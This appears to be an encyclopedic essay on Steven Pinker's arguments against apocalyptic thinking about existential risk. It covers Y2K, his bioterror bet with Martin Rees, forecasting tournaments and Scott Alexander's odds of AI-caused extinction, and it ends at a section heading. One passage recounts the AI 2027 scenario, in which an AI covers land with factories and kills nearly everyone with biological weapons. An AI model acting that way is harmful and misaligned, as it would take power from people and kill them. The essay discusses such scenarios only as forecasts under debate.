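# Steven Pinker's skepticism about existential risk and apocalyptic thinking

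## Pinker's case for progress and for treating threats as problems to solve

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and a two-time Pulitzer Prize finalist, as Shermer (2026) notes in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. He has written a dozen books, including popular works on language and the mind. Since *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of declining violence, he has also prominently defended the view that human life has been getting better. That view led him to argue with people who think civilization may end soon.

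An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to academia in 2002, and a small research field developed, covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroids and advanced AI. In 2018 Pinker named four of its institutes: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which closed in 2024), the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He objects less to their subject than to what he calls apocalyptic thinking, the habit of treating threats as the coming end of the world instead of as problems to solve.

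Pinker set out the case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which has a chapter on existential threats, and adapted it the same year into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. He replied to the book's critics in *Enlightenment Wars* (2019). On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker answered on 26 September with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), and Alexander responded on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker's longest contribution, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on 23 November.

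### Progress as the result of solving problems

Pinker's case for progress begins with measurements. In the Harvard Gazette's *Wielding data against doom and gloom* (2018), he says that extreme poverty has fallen from about 90 percent of the world's people to 10 percent, literacy has risen from about 15 percent to more than 85 percent, and average life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to 71. He credits these gains to people who used reason and science to improve human welfare, and to institutions that kept the improvements going. In *Enlightenment Wars*, he denies that this progress was inevitable and says that problems never run out, solutions create new ones, and some parts of life get worse while others improve.

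Pinker thinks the record of progress matters for the future because it counts against fatalism. In *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, Marchese (2021) asked him whether facing authoritarianism, a pandemic and a climate crisis at once was a sign of ruin. Pinker answered that random events cluster, so several crises in one year are not evidence of doom. He also argued that a world that has cut poverty from 90 percent to 9 percent has good reason to try to reach 6 percent, and then 5.

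Some of Pinker's readings of the trend have proved poor. In *Enlightenment Wars* he judged that populism appeared to have plateaued, but Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025. In *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, a profile published that autumn (McRedmond, 2025), Pinker described the political climate as what happens when a society stops robustly defending Enlightenment values. This is consistent with his thesis, since Pinker never claimed that progress would be uninterrupted, but it also makes progress depend on societies continuing to defend those values, which they may fail to do.

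Pinker calls the attitude that fits such a world "conditional optimism", a phrase from the economist Paul Romer. A complacent optimist is like a child waiting for presents, while a conditional optimist is like a child who wants a treehouse and sees that it can be built with wood, nails and some friends. Pinker's opponents often share this attitude. The existential-risk scholar Émile Torres, for example, endorses conditional optimism in a detailed critique of one section of Pinker's chapter on existential threats. So they disagree mostly about which threats are real and how large they are.

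### Sorting the threats

In the *Globe and Mail* essay, Pinker calls for ranking threats and begins to do so. He considers some of them imaginary. His main example is annihilation by AI, which he likens to the Y2K bug, the date-handling fault that many people expected to cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000. He thinks a designed intelligence need not crave power, and that people able to build one would test it before giving it control.

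Pinker takes famine and resource depletion more seriously, but he thinks people are already reducing these threats. He argues that the old prediction that population growth would cause mass starvation failed because of better agronomy, more democratic government and the demographic transition (the fall in birth rates as countries escape poverty and illiteracy). When the most accessible supplies of a raw material run low, he says, its price rises, so users economize, companies pursue deposits that were not worth extracting before, and inventors look for substitutes.

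This works only when people have to pay for what they use. A power station can emit carbon dioxide for free unless a government charges for it, so its owners face no rising price that would give them a reason to stop. Pinker therefore does not leave climate change to the market. He counts it, along with nuclear war, among the threats that are real and "nowhere near being solved", though solvable. He lists carbon pricing, zero-carbon energy, and carbon capture and storage as ways to address climate change. For nuclear weapons, he lists stronger international institutions, taking forces off high alert, more stable deterrence, and verified cuts that would eventually eliminate the weapons.

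As evidence that none of this is utopian, Pinker says the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 percent and its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP by 44 percent. He gives no starting year for either number in the essay.

The warhead figure fits the fall in military stockpiles from their mid-1980s peak of some 64,000 weapons, and it still holds. In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads, of which some 9,600 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. But the trend in military stockpiles has changed. The overall total has kept falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they had already retired, while China has expanded its arsenal to around 600. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A warhead count is also a loose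 guide to danger, because cutting stockpiles from 64,000 to 9,600 makes the worst possible war smaller but is little help in judging how likely a war is.

Emissions per dollar are weaker evidence, because they can fall while total emissions rise. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and each dollar of it produces 2 percent less carbon dioxide, emissions still go up by about 1 percent. Carbon per dollar has in fact kept falling since 2018, yet the Global Carbon Project projected record fossil emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025, up 1.1 percent on the year before. Warming depends on the accumulated total. Pinker does say that carbon per dollar has to reach zero, where the distinction between it and total emissions would vanish, but at 44 percent the distinction still matters a great deal.

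The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with nearly all of Pinker's proposed remedies but doubts that governments will adopt them in time. His *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* distinguishes whether conditional optimism is useful from whether it is true. Prisoners who could escape if they all cooperated would benefit from being hopeful together, but a prisoner who sees that the others have given up has no reason to hope. "Solvable" in Pinker's sense means that a practicable solution exists. Whether people will carry it out is a separate question, and the trends in warheads and carbon emissions since 2018 do not make the answer easy to predict.

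### The argument from lost civilizations

Much of Pinker's confidence in solutions comes from the physicist David Deutsch, whose influence Aaronson sees throughout the book. Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, once they know how. Pinker uses this idea against the claim that ours is the first civilization able to destroy itself. He replies that most civilizations have perished, and that the plagues, conquests, earthquakes and bad weather that historians blame were fatal only because the victims lacked the medicine, weapons or farming methods to withstand them. Deutsch gives the example of people who froze to death on top of the materials for a fire, and says that although the weather killed them in a sense, "the deeper explanation is lack of knowledge".

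Pinker concludes that technology has made this era uniquely safe from the dangers our ancestors could not stop. Astronomers can track asteroids, and engineers could nudge one off course. People might grow food under lamps if the sky went dark, and NASA has worked out a way to cool a supervolcano by pumping water through it to draw off the heat. The asteroid example has become stronger since 2018, because in September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

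The argument is sound for natural disasters, but protection from them adds less safety than it seems to. Pinker mentions that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. Taken as a rough guide, that puts the natural chance of human extinction at about one in a million per year, or one in 10,000 per century, and protection from nature cannot reduce the danger by more than that. If technology removed all of this risk but added a one-in-1,000 chance per century of extinction by some human invention, the total danger would be ten times what it was before. So the argument can show that the present is safe overall only if the man-made risks are tiny, and their size is in dispute.

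The historical comparison also has a gap. Earlier collapses were local, and people in China carried on when Rome fell. Better weapons might have saved conquered societies, but their conquerors often had them.

### Disasters that allow no second attempt

People usually gain the knowledge Deutsch has in mind by failing first. Farmers learned from bad harvests, and engineers made flying safe by studying crashes. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error is useless against existential risks, because nobody would be left to try again. The famines and shortages that Pinker lists among threats already being reduced all left survivors who could do things differently, so they are poor precedents for a threat that would leave none.

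Pinker's closest reply is in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which he wrote against Torres. He says that people who fear AI imagine an outlandish technology without safeguards, then announce that it must have them. He argues that engineers build in safeguards anyway, and gives the safety guard on his food processor as an example. If this is right in general, foresight can substitute for a second attempt.

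People can sometimes work on a threat before it causes a disaster, as they did when they started on asteroid defense without a large impact to prompt them. But asteroids obey well-understood physics, and defenses can be rehearsed on a harmless one. There is no comparable rehearsal for a nuclear war. Kitchen appliances are also a doubtful precedent, because their designers could learn from the many people who cut their fingers.

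Aaronson gives a historical version of the worry by imagining a book published in 1923 about the astonishing improvement in the condition of Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its author could have listed everything that would have to go wrong at once to wipe out the gains, and reasonably concluded that things would keep improving. The example doesn't refute Pinker, who doesn't claim that past progress guarantees anything, but it does show that a good trend gives little comfort when the possible loss is permanent.

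### What a record of survival can prove

Pinker also takes hope from the world having survived a nuclear-armed Stalin and Mao and the brinkmanship of the Cold War. The astronomer Martin Rees sees the same decades as very dangerous. He wrote in the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that the superpowers "could have stumbled towards Armageddon through muddle and miscalculation".

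Eight decades without nuclear war rule out very high yearly odds of one, but little else. Aaronson says that even a 0.5 percent chance per year would be catastrophically too high. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war would still be about 67 percent (0.995^80), and the chance of having one in the next hundred years would be 39 percent.

The historical record is even weaker evidence about disasters that would kill everyone. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was one in two or one in a million, because nobody would be around to look if it had died out. If observers are certain to find survival at either level of risk, finding it is not evidence for one level over the other. Philosophers disagree about how far this argument applies. Some hold that a person's own existence is still slight evidence for a safe world, since safe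 worlds end up with more people in them.

The objection does not affect most of *Enlightenment Now*. Wars, famines and epidemics leave survivors who count the dead, so this kind of selection does not distort the declines Pinker charts. It affects only the inference from those declines to conclusions about extinction. Pinker does not defend that inference strongly; he grants in the 2018 essay that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen.

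### Who solved the ozone hole

Pinker lists the ozone hole and nuclear testing in the atmosphere among the global problems that the world has dealt with. In both cases, people raised the alarm before governments acted. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The public had feared radioactive fallout for years before a 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere.

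The sociologist Mark Carrigan makes a similar complaint about social progress in *The emerging contours of (alt)liberal anti-leftism* (2020), arguing that Pinker attacks the kind of people who produced the gains he celebrates, such as the declines in racist language and corporal punishment. Pinker answers such critics in *Enlightenment Wars* with a distinction borrowed from Alexander. "Mistake theorists" treat politics like medicine, with everyone looking for the right diagnosis, and "conflict theorists" treat it like war. Pinker sides with the mistake theorists, for whom progress depends on applying knowledge.

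The ozone story doesn't clearly support either side. Chemistry revealed the danger, but the findings might have stayed in the journals if nobody had worried about them. The story is still a fairly good case for Pinker, because Molina and Rowland identified a cause and a remedy without declaring humanity doomed. Pinker doesn't object to warnings of that kind, and he calls his own approach the opposite of complacency. His difficulty is that a rule for telling real threats from imaginary ones has to work as early as 1974, when nobody had seen an ozone hole. At that stage the evidence is thin, and the person giving the warning may well look like a crank.

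### The bet with Martin Rees

Pinker and Rees once bet on a danger at that stage. Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge center on existential risk, began writing about biological hazards in 2002. He predicted on the Long Bets website that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effects as an attack. The wording excluded natural pandemics. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for a $400 stake, with the winnings going to charity.

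Rees and Pinker later laid out their reasons together in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a *New Statesman* article under Rees's byline. Rees argues that nuclear weapons take large, conspicuous facilities, while biotechnology is small in scale and has ordinary uses, so governments can't enforce rules about it worldwide any better than they can enforce drug laws. In 2011 two research groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make H5N1 influenza more virulent and more transmissible, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported synthesizing the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could synthesize smallpox too. Rees accepts Pinker's progress data but compares them to a financial record in which one sudden loss wipes out many years of gradual gains.

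Pinker agreed that pandemics follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. He still bet against Rees, arguing that doomsday predictions had all failed so far and that an extreme, narrowly specified kind of disaster with no precedent is a poor bet. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those few have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that complex plots tend to fail through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

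That multiplication is a good argument about terrorists but has almost no bearing on accidents. A laboratory leak can happen without malice if someone makes a mistake with a dangerous pathogen. The 2007 British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which the joint article mentions, began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory. Even for terrorism, the numbers can change. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layered defenses before the capability advances further. If AI tools spread the skill, the fraction in Pinker's multiplication grows.

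COVID-19 then did far more damage than the bet required, so the result depends on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed that they could not dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they put off settling. By June 2021 they were writing that the bet might never be settled. The science writer Ridley, a friend of both, expected Rees to end up paying and thought this would be the wrong result. Turley (2026) reports in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's COVID response, told CNN in August 2026 that a lab leak was the most likely explanation. One official's change of mind does not prove that the virus came from a lab, and neither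 bettor appears to have announced a settlement.

A ruling for Rees would seriously weaken Pinker's argument that an unprecedented kind of event is a bad bet, although a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is still very far from extinction. A ruling for Pinker would prove less, because someone who correctly put the chance of such a disaster at one in five would still lose the bet four times out of five.

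## Why Pinker thinks doom forecasts are inflated

Pinker's bet with Rees had a deadline and a casualty count, so in principle someone could settle it. Forecasts of human extinction have no such test, and Pinker judges them largely by how people come to believe them. In his 2018 essay, he argues that people are poor at judging small probabilities, so they imagine scenarios and treat whatever they can easily picture as likely, which is a form of availability bias. He adds negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news and bad prospects more weight than good ones. He also thinks that commentators who predict disaster look serious while measured ones look naive, and that religion and fiction supply a ready-made story in which technological pride is punished.

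### The psychology behind the diagnosis

The essay names no experiments, but psychologists have good evidence that vivid scenarios distort forecasts. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. An invasion plus a break in relations can't be more probable than a break for any reason. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent when the question mentioned only the break and 0.47 percent when it added the invasion as a plausible cause.

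The result is a good reason to be cautious about detailed stories such as *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored in 2025. Pinker recounts one of its endings, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. But AI could also cause a catastrophe in some way the story leaves out, so a catastrophe of some kind is more likely than this particular one.

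Pinker also says that people's estimates rise with the number of bad outcomes they can imagine. Tversky and Derek Koehler found something like this in 1994, when they asked Stanford students how Americans die. The students put natural causes as a whole at 58 percent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent. The true figure was about 92 percent, so listing the causes improved the estimate. For accidents, homicides and other unnatural deaths, the same procedure raised the estimate from 32 to 53 percent, when the true figure was about 8 percent. Listing more dangers tends to raise an estimate, but it makes the estimate more accurate only if people had been overlooking dangers before.

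The availability heuristic can also make people complacent. Many people go without flood insurance until they have seen a flood, and nobody has seen human extinction. Films may make up for the missing memories, but it isn't clear that they lead people to overestimate the risk.

The evidence on negativity bias fits Pinker's argument less well. Most of the experiments show that bad events hold attention and weigh heavily in decisions, not that they seem more probable. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, students mostly thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker discusses people's tendency to be hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about society. Extinction would be a misfortune for both, so it is hard to say which tendency more strongly affects people's estimates of its likelihood.

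Some experimental evidence supports the idea that gloom looks serious. Teresa Amabile found in 1983 that readers thought a book reviewer more intelligent when the review was negative. Pinker's extension of this idea from book reviewers to forecasters of doom is conjecture, though such forecasts could plausibly benefit the people who make them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) notes that forecasts can attract attention and build a reputation even if they fail, citing Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes. But predicting doom doesn't reliably earn respect. Alexander complained of being called paranoid and preposterous, then challenged Pinker to a debate.

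Pinker uses cultural history to argue that doom forecasts borrow from religion and fiction, citing Pandora's box, Faust, Frankenstein and more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world. But old stories of punishment don't quite show that people have long believed in extinction. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for most of history almost everyone in the West believed humanity was indestructible. The biblical apocalypse ends with a new world, so people who fear extinction have departed from the traditional story as well as borrowed from it.

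Torres had earlier checked the footnote behind Pinker's claim that these biases inflate experts' estimates. It cites pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that discuss terrorism and power laws but mention neither bias. Torres added that existential-risk researchers also write about cognitive biases, including ones that lead people to underestimate danger. Knowing about a bias doesn't make anyone immune, though, and the analysts in Istanbul were professionals. Pinker has given a reason to suspect that the experts' estimates are too high, but he hasn't measured whether they are.

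### The Y2K bug

Pinker's main example of experts falling for a doomsday story is Y2K. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a program might read the year as 1900. Pinker recalls predictions that elevators would stop, planes would fall from the sky and missiles would launch themselves. By his account, the world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming. Pinker, a former programmer, doubted the predictions. He was in New Zealand at midnight, and nothing happened there. He compares the programmers who took credit for preventing disaster to someone selling elephant repellent where there are no elephants, because many countries and small businesses that had done nothing to prepare had no trouble either.

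Many programmers reply that the Y2K repairs worked. Some programs certainly needed them. The US Social Security Administration found date problems as early as 1989 and spent the next decade correcting its software. Programs that people missed, or repaired badly, did fail. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a child with Down syndrome before anyone found the fault in May 2000. A faulty repair also stopped the Pentagon from processing data from some of its spy satellites for several hours.

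Pinker says of the Y2K bug that nobody made clear why a program would divide by the difference between two dates, which the bug would make zero. But a program could go wrong just by subtracting. If it stores the year 2000 as 00 and a birth year of 1965 as 65, it calculates an age of minus 65.

His comparison with places that did little to prepare is better evidence than the lack of disruption that night, since it gives some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. Italy and Russia started late and spent little, and neither suffered serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin made a similar case in 2005. The comparison is imperfect, however, because countries that prepared less often relied less on computers, and they used many of the same commercial products, which manufacturers had already corrected for everyone.

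The Y2K stories of falling planes and runaway missiles were probably wrong, because such disasters should have happened somewhere among those who had not prepared. Much of the work on banks and government payments was probably worthwhile. Some of the money was surely wasted, and the total spent was higher than Pinker says, since the US Commerce Department estimated the American cost alone at about $100 billion.

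Torres found that the *New York Times* item Pinker cites on Y2K took a similar middle position, calling much of the alarm overblown but some of the concerns legitimate. It also reported that lessons from the repairs helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker leaves this out. He does say that Y2K doesn't make every warning a false alarm. Y2K also can't show how common false alarms are, because it is a single case that he chose as an example of a false alarm.

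### Probabilities of things that have never happened

Another of Pinker's arguments would apply even to an unbiased forecaster. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often it ends in catastrophe. So when someone gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, Pinker says the number is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Some people who worry about AI partly agree. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

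Records of past disasters help less than one might hope. The sizes of wars, for example, roughly follow a power law, which is a fat-tailed distribution. Above some threshold size x0, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/x0)^(-a)

The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rare. If the threshold is a war that kills 1,000 people, the share of wars above it that kill more than a million, or 1,000 times the threshold, is 1,000^(-a). That share is 0.1 percent if a is 1, and about 3.2 percent, or about 32 times as high, if a is 0.5.

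A researcher with a short record could not tell these cases apart. The standard error of the estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. An estimate of 0.7 from 25 wars has a standard error of 0.14, and a 95 percent range of about 0.43 to 0.97. The chance of the huge war could then be from about 0.12 percent to 5 percent. This also assumes that the curve stays smooth, and Pinker points out that the few data points far along the tail usually stray from it.

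Pinker is right that such estimates are imprecise, but imprecision doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thinks exponents of 1 and 0.5 are equally likely should put the chance of the huge war at about 1.6 percent (the average of 0.1 and 3.2), or 16 times the lower figure. Pinker concludes that we know only that very bad things can happen. Torres replied that this is reason enough to spend modest sums investigating them.

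Pinker's two arguments are also in tension. Judging a forecast to be inflated requires some idea of the right number, but he says nobody can calculate that number for unprecedented events. He also makes estimates in words, describing exotic threats as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", and "minuscule" is as much an expression of someone's confidence as 0.0001 is. A catastrophe caused by a new technology may not fit any curve of past disasters, which leaves both sides relying on judgment.

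### What scored forecasts show

People who defend subjective probabilities reply that confidence can be informative, and that scoring forecasts can show whether it is. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers ask about measurable events with deadlines, then grade the answers with a Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

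Some people consistently forecast well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, the small minority with the best records, against 0.195 for regular forecasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

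A subjective estimate can be far better than a guess, but the evidence for this comes from questions whose answers can be checked. As Harford remarks, setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of extinction.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about both long-term dangers and nearer events in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people who predicted the nearer events well held particular views on the distant ones. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

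By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
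| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. Other forecasters have made the same mistake. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt found between 2021 and 2023 that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved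 hundreds of other important open problems.

These results count against any general rule that forecasts about AI run too high. They don't show that forecasts of catastrophe run too low, because a system good enough to win a mathematics medal isn't necessarily dangerous. The forecasters also overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

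The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions as a whole, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the scores are little help in choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent. They do weaken one possible argument for the lower number, that superforecasters must be right about AI risk because they are good at forecasting. If superforecasters expected little danger partly because they expected slow progress, they have a reason to revise their estimate.

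AI systems now make such forecasts too, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models was a 6 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and a panel of human experts gave 2 percent on a similar question. This is an especially untraditional forecasting question, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions.

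### Alexander's odds of extinction

Alexander's own estimate is much higher, and for a worse outcome. Pinker links to two of his posts, which give odds of one in five and one in three that AI will wipe out humanity, and notes that these odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice, presents Pinker's response to such odds as "moods with decimal points", which would be a blunter version of what Pinker wrote about subjective confidence in 2018.

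The spread of estimates lends the gibe some support. When Alexander gave his figure of about a third in 2023, he also listed other people's, from 2 percent for Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They know one another's arguments well but still differ by a factor of 45, which suggests that the arguments don't determine the number very tightly.

But without numbers, Aaronson and Yudkowsky could both say that AI might kill everyone, and a listener would not learn how far apart they are. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on a threat, and one that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible, even if nobody has estimated its probability.

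Pinker has put his own confidence to the test by betting against Rees. In his September letter, he shares Alexander's appreciation of bets but says they should be about verifiable predictions. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. People can bet on earlier steps, such as how capable AI becomes or how much damage it does, but they would still disagree about what those steps imply about the risk of extinction.

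Correcting for bias may still leave the estimate too high to ignore. The invasion story in Istanbul roughly tripled the average forecast. If bias had inflated Alexander's odds tenfold, the corrected range would be about 2 to 3 percent. That would still be at least 200 times the natural extinction risk over a century, which is roughly one in 10,000. Pinker needs arguments about AI itself to bring Alexander's number down to a negligible one.

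### A belief can be tempting and true

Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Someone who fears a disease because of a frightening film may still have it. Pinker accepts this, writing that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real", and then argues that nobody can measure such risks.

Pinker's psychological explanation of doom forecasts matters most when a forecaster offers only an intuition. Such a prediction is poor evidence if the forecaster would have made it whether or not the danger was real. The explanation matters much less when the forecaster gives reasons, because other people can examine those regardless of what prompted them. Critics could explain Pinker's skepticism in a similar way, since he is famous for books about progress and might find it unwelcome that progress could end in catastrophe, but this would not refute him either.

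In 2019 Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of taking several quotations out of context. Pinker had introduced the dangers of fatalism with one of them, a statement in a *New York Times* book review that grim facts should lead a reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed". The book was about nuclear weapons, and Torres argued that the reviewer meant only that someone would probably use such weapons again. Torres also objected that Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who dismiss the AI threat, although Russell worries about badly designed AI.

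Torres gave the most attention to Pinker's quotation from the writer Eric Zencey, who wrote that "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking" and that living in the Last Days gives a person's life historical meaning. Pinker had taken the quotation from a 2015 article in the magazine *Reason*, and Torres traced it to an essay Zencey published in 1988. Zencey told Torres that it was "accurate but taken completely out of context", and complained that people used it to suggest he rejected the idea of an ecological apocalypse.

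Pinker answered that he had quoted apt sayings, not attributed positions to the people who wrote them. He defended including Russell by saying that Russell had also listed reasons for optimism. This defense works better for the sayings than for Russell, because a list of experts is evidence about what experts think, and readers need to know if one of them is worried.

Pinker quoted Zencey fairly but incompletely. Zencey had confirmed to him that the essay warned about the narcissistic appeal of apocalyptic thinking, which is what Pinker quoted it to show. But a reader of *Enlightenment Now* would have had no reason to suspect that Zencey thought an apocalypse might really be coming. Zencey had also told Pinker that the appeal of such thinking "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker agreed, but said he thought Zencey had underestimated the human capacity for innovation and was wrong for that reason.

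## Pinker's claim that predicting doom does harm

Pinker also objects to doom forecasts because of their effect on the people who hear them. In the 2018 essay, he argues that false alarms can do much more damage than prompting unnecessary precautions. They can cause disasters of their own, exotic dangers can draw worry and money away from real ones, and people who expect the end may stop trying to prevent it. The theme reappeared in September 2026, when *Quillette* ran his letter to Alexander under the line that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

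### False alarms that cause disasters

One of Pinker's examples is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s John F. Kennedy and other American politicians said that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The scare helped politicians justify building more weapons, but Pinker overstates its effect when he says it set off the arms race of the 1960s. The American stockpile had already grown from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

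The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a clearer case. George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Saddam Hussein's nuclear plans, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the war and the violence that followed.

Pinker also blames such fears for the great powers' refusal to promise that they won't use nuclear weapons first. He says they want to keep the option of a nuclear response to bioterror and cyberattacks. This is only part of the explanation, because the main American reason during the Cold War was to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. China, also a great power, has had a no-first-use pledge since 1964.

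These were ordinary security scares rather than fears of human extinction. In each, a government feared an enemy attack and armed itself or struck first. Zach Freitas-Groff, a blogger sympathetic to both Pinker and AI safety researchers, similarly argues in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that alarm about a particular nuclear power may start an arms race, but talk of gradual disarmament should not. Pinker himself talks about nuclear danger to reduce it.

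The Iraq example is more relevant given the reasoning behind the war. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty. People who think any chance of extinction justifies any countermeasure make the same mistake. A careful forecaster would treat a 1 percent chance as 1 percent and weigh the harm the response might do, but politicians may not be so careful.

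A warning about a technology can also turn into fear of a rival who might build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the American project that followed the letter built one. Something similar may have happened with AI. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to get to advanced AI first. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that AI company leaders are sincere, since they gave the same warnings before they had companies. If they were sincere, their fear of AI may have helped start the race to build it. This is a better example for Pinker than the missile gap, though the warnings could be true even if they backfired.

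Torres replies by citing alarms that people should have heeded, such as the warnings about Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and one that governments did act on, about the ozone hole. Pinker and Torres both rely on selected examples. Finding out whether alarms do more harm than good would require counting the true and false ones, including those that governments ignored, and nobody has done this for warnings of catastrophe.

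### A finite budget of worry

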